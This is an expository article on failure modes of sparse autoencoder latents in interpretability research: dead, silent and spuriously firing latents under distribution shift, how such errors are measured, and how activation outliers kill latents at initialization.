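# Dead, silent and spuriously firing latents in sparse autoencoders under distribution shift

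## How a sparse autoencoder works and how a latent can fail

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions picked from a long list. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a tone of voice. They use SAEs to study what a model represents while it processes a text, and sometimes to build detectors or steer the model's output. These uses depend on a latent firing when its concept is present and staying at zero when it isn't. Many latents never fire, miss cases of their concept, or fire when it is absent. A latent that does well on the SAE's training text can also do badly on other text.

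### Activations, and why one neuron serves several concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central vector is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream or on the output of a single component inside a layer.

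Such a vector is hard to interpret one number at a time. In some layers each number is the output of a neuron, and few neurons respond to only one thing, such as the colour blue, which would make them easy to label. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the AI company Anthropic's summary of its own research, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are usually called "polysemantic".

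*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction and represent many more concepts than it has neurons, with every neuron taking part in many of them. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, concepts interfere with each other. When one is present, the vector also points slightly along the directions of others, as if they were faintly present too. This interference stays low as long as most concepts are absent from most tokens, because few of them then occur together. This explanation is called the superposition hypothesis, and it remains unproven for large models. *Understanding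 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE looks for the concept directions without anyone telling it what the concepts are. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a one-layer transformer; in Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, the announcement of that work, a layer of 512 neurons became more than 4,000 latents. The computation has three steps:

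$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$z = \sigma(a)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ numbers, and $m$ is the number of latents, usually much larger than $n$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows; row $i$, written $w_i$, is the encoder direction of latent $i$. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives each latent a constant offset. The result $a$ holds the pre-activations, one score per latent, and each score says how far $x$ points along that latent's encoder direction. The function $\sigma$ is the sparsity rule, which sets most scores to zero. What remains is $z$, and latent $i$ fires when $z_i > 0$. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the latent's decoder direction, and all the columns together form the dictionary. The vector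 $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction $\hat{x}$. (Some papers leave out the subtraction of $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the first line, which makes no real difference, since $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb it.)

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder both detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly. The direction that makes a latent fire, $w_i$, can differ from the direction it adds to the reconstruction, $d_i$.

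Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on many or large latent activations, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses; some designs omit this penalty. The formula contains no concepts, so a person or another language model assigns one to each latent afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. Papers often use "feature" for both the latent and the thing it is supposed to represent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) distinguishes the two, which is necessary for discussing failure because a failure is a mismatch between them.

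### What a latent needs in order to fire

Four sparsity rules are in common use. They differ in the cutoff that a latent's score has to clear.

| Rule | Latent $i$ fires when | Where the cutoff comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | $a_i > 0$ | Zero, for every latent and every input |
| TopK | $a_i$ is among the $k$ largest scores on this input | The scores of the other latents on the same input |
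| BatchTopK, in use | $a_i > \theta$ | One shared number, estimated from batches of data |
| JumpReLU | $a_i > \theta_i$ | The latent's own threshold, learned in training |

ReLU is the oldest and most permissive of these activation functions. A latent is active whenever its score is positive, and only the training penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the sum of all the latent values multiplied by $\lambda$, keeps the number of active latents down. The penalty also reduces the values of latents that should be active, an effect called shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses a toy example to describe a second problem. Suppose a latent's score is high when its concept is present, and low but not always negative when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the low positive scores through as false positives. Lowering the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ would remove them, but it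 would also lower the scores by the same amount when the concept is present.

TopK replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the values of the $k$ highest-scoring latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2024) uses this rule because it sets the number of active latents directly and avoids shrinkage. Under TopK, a latent whose score hasn't changed can stop firing because another latent's score went up. The rule also still selects $k$ latents on a token that carries almost no information.

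That rigidity is what Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to loosen. During training, BatchTopK takes a batch of $B$ activation vectors and keeps the $B \times k$ largest scores in the whole batch, so a rich token can have more than $k$ active latents and a poor one fewer. Outside training this would be awkward, because whether a latent fired on one text would depend on which other texts happened to share its batch. So Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest surviving positive value in each of a number of batches, average these minima, and use the average as a fixed threshold:

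$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

where $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on item $i$ of batch $X$. The budget is gone at this point. If scores run higher on new data than on the data behind $\theta$, more latents fire, and if they run lower, fewer do.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and leaves scores above it unchanged. Training penalizes the number of active latents rather than the size of their activations. Because this number changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimate one from the training inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. In their derivation, the threshold stops moving where the average reconstruction benefit of one more borderline firing equals the penalty weight $\lambda$. This break-even point depends on the training data and can differ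 from the cutoff between "concept present" and "concept absent". Still, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests that separate thresholds can settle near the right cutoff for each latent, whereas a single BatchTopK threshold may be too high for some latents and too low for others.

In an invented example, five latents have the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. Under ReLU, the first four fire. Under TopK with $k = 2$, or with a shared threshold of 0.5, the first two fire. If the third latent's score rises to 0.7 and the others stay the same, TopK drops the second latent even though its score has not changed, while the shared threshold lets the first three fire. Under JumpReLU, the change does not affect whether the second latent fires, because that depends only on its own score and threshold. A firing latent's active margin is the distance between its score and the cutoff. Under TopK, a rise in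 other latents' scores can eliminate that margin.

### The ways to fail

For one latent and one input there are four possible outcomes.

| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | Correct firing | Silent latent (false negative) |
| **Concept absent** | Spurious firing (false positive) | Correct silence |

Recall is the share of inputs carrying the concept that make the latent fire (the top-left cell divided by the top row's total). Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur where the concept is present (the same cell divided by the left-hand column's total). A latent fires on individual tokens, so for a whole phrase or sentence, one convention is to count the latent as active if it fires on any of the tokens in question.

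Take an imaginary latent with the label "the game of chess" and four sentences.

- "He lost at chess on Sunday." The latent fires, correctly.
- "She castled early and won the endgame." It does not fire, though the sentence is about chess. The latent is silent here.
- "The chess pie cooled on the sill." It fires, but chess pie is a custard dessert from the American South. The firing is spurious.
- "The bus came late again." It does not fire, correctly.

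Recall and precision are both one half. If the label were changed to "the word *chess*", the same latent would make no mistakes on these four sentences. Every count of silent or spurious cases therefore depends on some independent standard for when the concept is present.

A dead latent is the extreme case. It fires on no input in the sample, so the left-hand column of the table is empty. Its recall is zero if its concept occurs at all, its precision is undefined, and nobody can label it from its firings. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample and on the cutoff. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without a firing. Barez and colleagues mention a firing rate below 0.01%, or one token in 10,000, as a possible criterion. A latent that fires once per million tokens, perhaps because its concept is rare, is dead by the 0.01% criterion but would normally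 be alive by the 10-million-token one. A latent that is dead on English web pages may fire on Korean poetry or computer code.

### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift means a difference between the activations behind the SAE's training and those that someone later feeds to it. The SAE's weights stay put. If a change in the input turns $x$ into $x + \delta$, the score of latent $i$ changes by exactly $w_i \cdot \delta$, and this can carry it across a cutoff in either direction, whether or not anything happened to the concept. Several kinds of change matter in practice:

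- paraphrase, where the meaning stays and the wording differs;
- a new topic or domain, such as medical notes for an SAE with general web text behind it;
- another language;
- a later date, with names, products and events that the training text could not contain;
- longer context (Gao and colleagues trained on stretches of 64 tokens, Bussmann and colleagues on at most 128, and real documents and conversations run far longer);
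- unusual prompts, including odd formats and text that someone designed to get past a safeguard;
- a changed model, for instance after further training, so that the very same sentence produces different activations.

A shift can also expose an existing fault. Suppose the chess latent fires on 95% of the passages that name the game and on 20% of those that only describe play. If 90% of the chess passages in the training text name the game, the latent's recall there is 87.5%. On a site for players, where only half the chess passages name the game, recall falls to 57.5%, even though the latent still fires at the same rate on each kind of passage.

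### Aggregate scores and faithful decomposition

Researchers usually judge an SAE as a whole, with averages over many tokens. Three are standard:

- Reconstruction error is the mean of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, often divided by the error from always guessing the average activation.
- L0 is the mean number of latents active on a token.
- ΔCE is the rise in the language model's own prediction loss (its cross-entropy) when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ inside it.

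None of them refers to a particular latent or its concept, so a good average can hide silent and spurious cases.

"Faithful" has two senses here. In *Jumping Ahead*, a decomposition is faithful if the reconstruction is close to the original activation. In a stricter sense, it is faithful if the active latents match what the model represents and uses on that input, with nothing important missing and nothing invented. A decomposition can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Barez and colleagues explain that when dictionary directions overlap heavily, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and a low error doesn't show which of them corresponds to the model's own concepts. Because the stricter sense covers what the model uses, it also requires a causal effect. Switching a latent off or on should change the model's behaviour in the way we would expect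 from the latent's concept.

Bolik and colleagues turn the strict sense into a test case. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel", the latents for the shovel should stay active and some for yellow should join them. A TopK SAE cannot do this on a single token because it already has its maximum number of active latents, so each new one replaces one that was active before. The other rules allow it. However, the test relies on the model representing a yellow shovel as shovel plus yellow. If the model combines the two in a more tangled way, an SAE that drops a few shovel latents might be tracking the model correctly.

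## How missed and spurious firing are measured

Counting a latent's errors requires an independent standard for when its concept is present. The usual list of the texts on which the latent fires most strongly is not such a standard. It cannot include misses, because the latent fired on every text in it. It is also a poor guide to spurious firing, because the strongest firings are not a representative sample. The top twenty examples can all match the concept while thousands of weaker firings do not. EleutherAI, a research group that in July 2024 published a tool for labelling latents automatically, found in SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 that weak firings tend to be less related to a latent's apparent concept than strong ones.

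Researchers use four standards to judge whether a latent has missed a concept or fired spuriously: a written label, a linear probe, synthetic data with known concepts, and the latent's own activating examples, used as a pattern for new text. A fault in any of these standards can look like a fault in the latent.

### Written labels

The most direct standard is a sentence that describes the concept. A person or a language model decides for each text whether the description fits, and any mismatch with the latent's firing counts as an error. The count changes with the wording, as it did for the chess latent. EleutherAI's example is a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the label is "the word *stop*", every bus stop counts as a miss and the latent seems to have poor recall. If the label is "*stop* after *don't*", every firing after "won't" counts as spurious and the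 latent seems to have poor precision. (EleutherAI grades the label as a predictor of the latent, so in its account the terms swap, and the broad label has high recall and low precision. Papers in this field use both conventions.)

Labels can be too narrow or too general. When EleutherAI's labelling model was given only the examples on which a latent fired most strongly, it wrote labels too narrow to cover the weaker firings. Its labels were better when it was given examples from the whole range of firing strengths. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found that automatic descriptions were sometimes too general.

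Reporting only one of the two error rates makes this worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested scoring metrics by swapping the correct concept for a worse one and checking whether the score dropped. In one test the worse concept lacked some of the correct labels, and in the other it was too generic. Most metrics failed at least one of the tests. The share of a neuron's firings that the concept covers, which corresponds to a latent's precision, passed the missing-labels test with 98.66% accuracy. It scored 0% on the other test because a label as generic as "text" covers every firing and so gives the latent perfect precision.

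Using human annotations removes the need for a labelling model, but missed and spurious firing remain hard to measure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to attributes that people had marked in image collections, including a set of bird photographs. Some failures came from noise in the annotations. In another, none of the four images retrieved for birds with purple underparts showed the attribute, which the paper attributes to the SAE having seen too few such birds to learn a latent for them. Groups of complementary latents also matched the bird attributes better than any single latent did, so a latent with low recall may be one of several that share a concept. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a latent that matches an annotation by chance, so the precision and recall of the best match should be measured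 on data that wasn't used to select it.

For some latents, judging firings against a label for the input does not work. EleutherAI describes one that fires on assorted function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but whose decoder direction makes the model more likely to write "she" or "her" next. Any label about the input would make most of its firings look spurious, because the latent represents what the model is about to write.

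### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activation vectors labelled for one concept. It computes a score $u \cdot x + c$ for each activation vector $x$ and classifies the concept as present when the score exceeds a cutoff. An SAE's encoder makes the same kind of calculation for a single latent, but the probe learns its direction $u$ from labelled examples.

The similarity makes the probe a useful standard. Suppose the chess latent stays silent on "She castled early and won the endgame." The latent may be right, because the model may not have represented the sentence as being about chess. But if a probe detects chess in the same activation vector, one direction was enough to read off the concept, and the latent missed it. The metric for absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, relies on probes for the same reason.

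But a probe inherits the errors in its labels, and it can learn a cue that merely accompanies the concept. If most of the chess passages in its training set name a grandmaster, it may classify a passage about a grandmaster's divorce as chess, and the chess latent will be charged with a miss for correctly not firing. A probe also shows only that the concept can be read from $x$, not that the model uses it. Under distribution shift, the probe may fail along with the latent or instead of it, so a disagreement between them does not alone show which is wrong.

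### The latent's own examples

EleutherAI also tried asking a language model to write ten texts to fit each label, for 300 latents of a GPT-2 SAE. A significant fraction of the labels produced no text that made the latent fire. The label could be at fault, or the model that wrote the texts, or the latent. Earlier attempts to measure sensitivity mostly had the same ambiguity, since they too went through a description; a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for instance, used one to filter existing text for relevant passages. Tian and colleagues leave the description out. Their method has four steps:

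1. Run the SAE over 2 million tokens of ordinary text, in stretches of 128 tokens, and collect 15 examples for each latent. Ten are its strongest firings, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong firings. Each example is a snippet with the token that made the latent fire and ten tokens on either side.
2. Discard the latents that are hard to test fairly. A latent drops out if it has fewer than 15 examples, or if it fires on fewer than 90% of its own snippets once they stand alone.
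3. Show the 15 snippets to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep whatever the examples share and vary only as much as they do. One request yields ten texts.
4. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the share of them on which it fires.

For a latent that fires on watermelons, one real snippet describes a Densuke watermelon expected to sell for $600, and one new text lists the ingredients for a sorbet. When Tian and colleagues added an automatic description to the request in early trials, the latents fired less often on the resulting texts.

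They looked most closely at an SAE with about a million latents for Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 remained after the second step. Most had high sensitivity, though scores covered the full range. The usual test of a latent is how well a language model can predict its firing from a written description. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on this test, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (just under 2%) on a fifth or fewer. A description or a list of top examples would not reveal which latents these few are. Across all 2,061, sensitivity correlated only weakly with the description score (0.24) and hardly at all with how often a latent fires (−0.06).

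These results depend on the new texts resembling the old ones, so Tian and colleagues had people check. The raters saw several of a latent's activating snippets and one further text, without knowing where it came from, and judged how closely it was related to them. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to make their latent fire, the raters called 79% indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They called 83% of 24 genuine activating snippets indistinguishable, and put all 16 texts written for some other latent in the two lowest categories. The samples are small, and at least one rater was an author of the paper, but the comparison was blind and the gap was only four points, so most of these misses are probably real.

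Some latents may fail to fire because the trigger word comes too early in the text. About 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the word meant to trigger the latent, and latents failed more often on these texts. Eight latents had a sensitivity of zero despite a description score above 0.9, and Tian and colleagues suspect that an early trigger explains three of them.

Sensitivity is narrower than recall. It measures how reliably a latent fires on new texts that share the pattern in its own examples. The imaginary chess latent from the previous section fires on the word "chess" and misses descriptions of play. All 15 of its snippets would contain the word, and so would the new texts. Its sensitivity could therefore be perfect even if it missed half of the passages about the game. The method cannot detect spurious firing, because a latent that fired on every text would score 1.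 It generates new texts with the same pattern, whereas paraphrase tests of TopK SAEs reword a given sentence while keeping its meaning.

The comparison across dictionary sizes is less vulnerable to these objections, because the same procedure applies to every SAE. Tian and colleagues compared 29 JumpReLU SAEs, with 65,000 to about a million latents, from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in the narrowest SAEs to 0.85–0.87 in the widest, so the share of misses roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. The decline remained after they reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones.

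They then tested SAEs of seven variants on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The variants were:

- ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU;
- Gated, which separates the decision to fire from the estimate of strength;
- P-anneal, a ReLU design whose penalty changes shape during training;
- Matryoshka, which trains nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct the input on their own, so that the smallest subset has to learn general concepts.

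With L0 held close to 80, sensitivity fell as width grew in all seven SAE variants, including Matryoshka, which was designed to cope with the problems of wide dictionaries. ReLU SAEs did worst on Gemma and were among the worst on Pythia, but the results were too noisy to rank the other variants. At a fixed width, SAEs with more active latents per token tended to have higher sensitivity.

The requirement that a latent fire on its own snippets removed 51% of the sampled latents at an SAE width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend when they repeated the Gemma Scope analysis with other cutoffs, but the published average sensitivity at a width of a million describes only the fifth of the sample that fires reliably without much context. The latents removed may be more or less sensitive on full-length documents.

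### Synthetic data with known features

Every standard for a real language model is approximate, because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic activations. The benchmark contains 16,384 artificial features that stand in for concepts, and the researchers know exactly which features are present in each activation vector.

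Each feature $i$ has a direction $f_i$ of length one in a space of 768 dimensions. Since there are far more features than dimensions, the directions overlap. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15. To produce one activation vector, the generator draws a random number $g_i$ for every feature from a standard normal distribution, with mild correlations between features. Feature $i$ is present when $g_i$ exceeds a threshold that gives it the intended firing rate $p_i$:

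$$s_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A feature that is present gets a random strength $c_i$, on average between 4 and 5, and the vector is the sum of everything present plus a constant $b$:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} s_i c_i f_i + b$$

The firing rates follow a power law, from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each feature in a tree has up to four children, to a depth of three levels below the root. A child can be present only when its parent is, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. Two children of the same parent never occur together. The generator raises the children's initial probabilities so that these rules don't make them too rare. A typical sample contains about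 34 features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million such vectors. The SAEs are deliberately too narrow, because those for language models presumably are as well. Each latent then goes with the known feature whose direction is closest to its decoder direction, and the evaluation treats the latent as a yes-or-no classifier for that feature. It counts correct, spurious and missed firings, computes precision $P$ and recall $R$, and combines them into the F1 score:

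$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The reported figure is the mean over all latents. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, the documentation for the benchmark, gives these averages at two levels of sparsity:

| SAE type | F1 at L0 = 25 | F1 at L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (with BatchTopK) | 0.879 | 0.860 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.818 |
| ReLU with a penalty | 0.556 | 0.578 |
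| Matching pursuit | 0.446 | 0.444 |

Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting what each one explains before choosing the next. They perform worst here, and even the best design falls noticeably short of perfect.

An F1 score does not show which kind of error a latent makes. A score of 0.73 could mean perfect precision and a recall of 0.58, or the reverse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also plot precision and recall separately, for values of L0 between 15 and 45. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, which agrees with the link between L0 and sensitivity in Tian and colleagues' data. In the table, BatchTopK's F1 rises by almost 0.09 when it goes from 25 active latents to 20. This change should reduce recall, so the gain in precision must be the larger effect. Spurious firing was therefore already lowering its F1 considerably at L0 = 25, which is about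 the true number of active features among the 4,096 most common. The Matryoshka SAE's F1 instead falls slightly at the lower setting, apparently because more of its latents die.

The training and test vectors come from the same generator, so all these errors occur without any distribution shift. The vectors did contain the information needed to detect the features, since linear probes for the 4,096 most common ones reached a mean F1 of 0.974. However, the probes had labels and a cutoff tuned to each feature, while the SAEs had neither. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Chanin later let Anthropic's model Claude search for better designs, which raised the best SAE F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes on this data. But the search chose its designs by their score on one synthetic model, and Chanin suspects that part of the gain is specific to that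 model. His results on real language models have been mixed so far.

Bolik and colleagues used invented features and recorded which latents fired for each of two features alone, then put both features into one input and checked which of those latents still fired. Hardly any unexpected latents fired, so precision stayed close to one, but recall fell because some of the expected latents went silent. They suggest that a latent which mixes several features can drop below the ReLU threshold when features combine. Because the expected latents are defined by the SAE's own behaviour on single features, a latent that fired wrongly on one of those features would still count as expected.

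There is no guarantee that real models resemble the synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess the number of features, their overlap and the depth of the hierarchy, and they assumed that every concept is a single direction. These choices can affect the results. When they made the strength of each feature vary much more from sample to sample, F1 fell for every type of SAE, because a weak instance of a feature is hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features. The benchmark is good evidence that SAEs miss features and detect absent ones even under favorable conditions, but it tells us little about how often they do so in a language model.

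### Base rates

Precision has a further complication, which arises even when the standard is perfect. It depends on how common the concept is in the data. Let $r$ be the latent's recall, $f$ the share of inputs without the concept on which it fires anyway, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that carry the concept (the base rate). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

Take a latent with a recall of 80% that fires on 0.1% of the inputs without its concept. In a million inputs, its record looks like this:

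| | Concept in 1% of inputs | Concept in 0.01% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the concept | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct firings | 8,000 | 80 |
| Spurious firings | 990 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 89% | 7% |

The latent's error rates have not changed, but there are far fewer correct firings to set against the same thousand spurious ones. To get back to 89% precision at this lower base rate, the latent could fire on only one in 100,000 of the inputs without its concept. Half of its firings are already wrong when the concept appears in about one input in 800. Precision also varies with base rate within a single dictionary. With these error rates, a latent would have a precision of 99.8% on the most common feature in SynthSAEBench and 29% on the rarest.

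A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, and test sets often have an artificial one. In a set where half the texts contain the concept, this latent's precision would be 99.9%. A small set would probably miss the spurious firing, since the chance of seeing none in twenty random texts that lack the concept is 98%. The latent's list of top examples could also be entirely correct, because 80 correct firings are more than enough to fill it if they are the strongest.

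Recall and the false-positive rate $f$ carry over to new data better than precision does, but only if the kinds of text stay the same. On a baking site, chess pie would appear far more often than on the web at large, so the chess latent's $f$ would rise while $\pi$ fell. The rate $f$ is an average over all text that lacks the concept, and most random text is nothing like the concept. EleutherAI therefore calls random counterexamples a weak test, and suggests taking harder ones from texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions. Other tests create hard cases by removing the verbal cues and keeping the rest of the text, or by keeping the cues and removing the rest.

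## Latents that never fire

The tests in the previous section require a latent to fire at least sometimes, so they can't be applied to dead latents, which still take up places in the dictionary. Gao and colleagues mention an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own experiments on GPT-2, up to 90% of the latents died when no precautions were taken, and reconstruction became substantially worse.

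### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training moves each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. For latent $i$ on a single input, the gradients of the encoder and decoder directions are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial a_i}\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\, z_i\, (x - \hat{x})$$

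When a latent doesn't fire, $z_i = 0$, so its decoder gradient is zero. Its encoder gradient is also zero, because a small change in the score $a_i$ leaves $z_i$ at zero, so $\partial z_i / \partial a_i = 0$.

A latent learns only from the inputs on which it fires. One that is silent on some inputs can still learn from the rest, but training does not update a dead latent, even if its direction would be ideal for reducing the SAE's error. It can fire again only if something else changes. The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ enters every latent's score, so a change in it can lift a dead latent above the cutoff. Under TopK, a dead latent can also fire again if the scores of competing latents fall.

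### Dead on which sample?

The 10-million-token window that Gao and colleagues use to declare a latent dead is a long one. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 for the final count. They found that the share of dead latents hardly changed with more than 100,000 examples, so a larger sample would not have altered their totals much. It could still alter the verdict on an individual latent. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of all tokens, and firings are independent, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

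$$(1 - p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens. In a sample of 10 million, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. Real firings cluster, since a text that mentions a rare subject once tends to mention it again, and this makes long stretches without a firing more likely.

The order of the data can also affect which latents count as dead. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, a neural weather-forecasting model. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 points, each with its own activation vector. Their window for counting a latent as dead was 5 million vectors, which is 122 snapshots of the globe, or about a month of weather at four snapshots a day. Some of their latents are seasonal. If an SAE received the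 snapshots in chronological order, a latent for a summer pattern could count as dead every winter.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found "dead" latents in their synthetic benchmark that did fire occasionally, though far less often than once per window. The label seems fair here because even the rarest feature in the benchmark appears 500 times in a million samples, and a latent that fires much more rarely cannot be tracking any feature properly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training got stuck in a poor solution. In a language model, however, a latent with the same firing rate might be a good detector of something rare.

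The number of latents that never fire is even harder to interpret in a narrow domain. A latent for Korean poetry, for example, should never fire on a hospital's records. When someone applies an SAE to such records, the latents that stop firing include some that are correctly silent and some that miss a concept that is present. Telling them apart requires a probe or another independent standard.

### How the average activation kills latents

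Simon and colleagues investigated why TopK SAEs with identical settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Most of the latents were dead before training began, although the researchers had first guessed that something in the activations gradually damaged training.

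In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activation vector have a large value that barely changes from one input to the next. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. At the start of training the SAE's constants are zero, so the score of latent $i$ is $w_i \cdot x$, and it splits into two parts:

$$a_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input. Simon and colleagues call it the shift, which is unrelated to distribution shift. The second part, the signal, depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's encoder direction has −0.01 in the large dimension, the shift contributes about −10 on every input, and the signal is almost never large enough to offset this. A latent with +0.01 there gets about +10 and fires on every input.

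The balance between the two parts depends on one ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations, no longer the sparsity rule. Simon and colleagues rescale each token's vector to a common length before measuring $\gamma$, because large differences in length inflate $\sigma$ even though a vector's length doesn't affect which latents rank highest on it. Without rescaling, layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B with higher $\gamma$ even seemed to have fewer dead latents.

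From $\gamma$ they derive the share of latents that are dead at the start:

1. The initial encoder directions are random vectors of length one. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the product of such a vector with a fixed vector $v$ is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of $\lVert v \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. The constant parts of the scores therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{n}$ across latents, and the signal has one of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{n}$.
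2. Over $N$ inputs, a latent's signal peaks at roughly $C$ of its own standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For 100,000 inputs, $C = 4.26$.
3. Under ReLU, a latent is dead if even this peak leaves its score below zero. This happens when $w_i \cdot \mu < -C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{n}$.
4. Dividing both sides by $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{n}$ turns the left side into a standard normal variable and the right side into $-C/\gamma$. The number of dimensions cancels out.

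$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Under TopK, a positive score isn't enough. The latent must also be among the $k$ highest of all $m$ latents on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts decide the ranking almost alone, so the cutoff is nearly the same for every input. It lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/m)$ standard deviations up the distribution of constant parts, and replacing zero with this cutoff gives

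$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, $t_k$ is about 2.42. The formulas then give these rates:

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3.3% (unreliable) |
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.1% |
| 15 | 38.8% | 98.4% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

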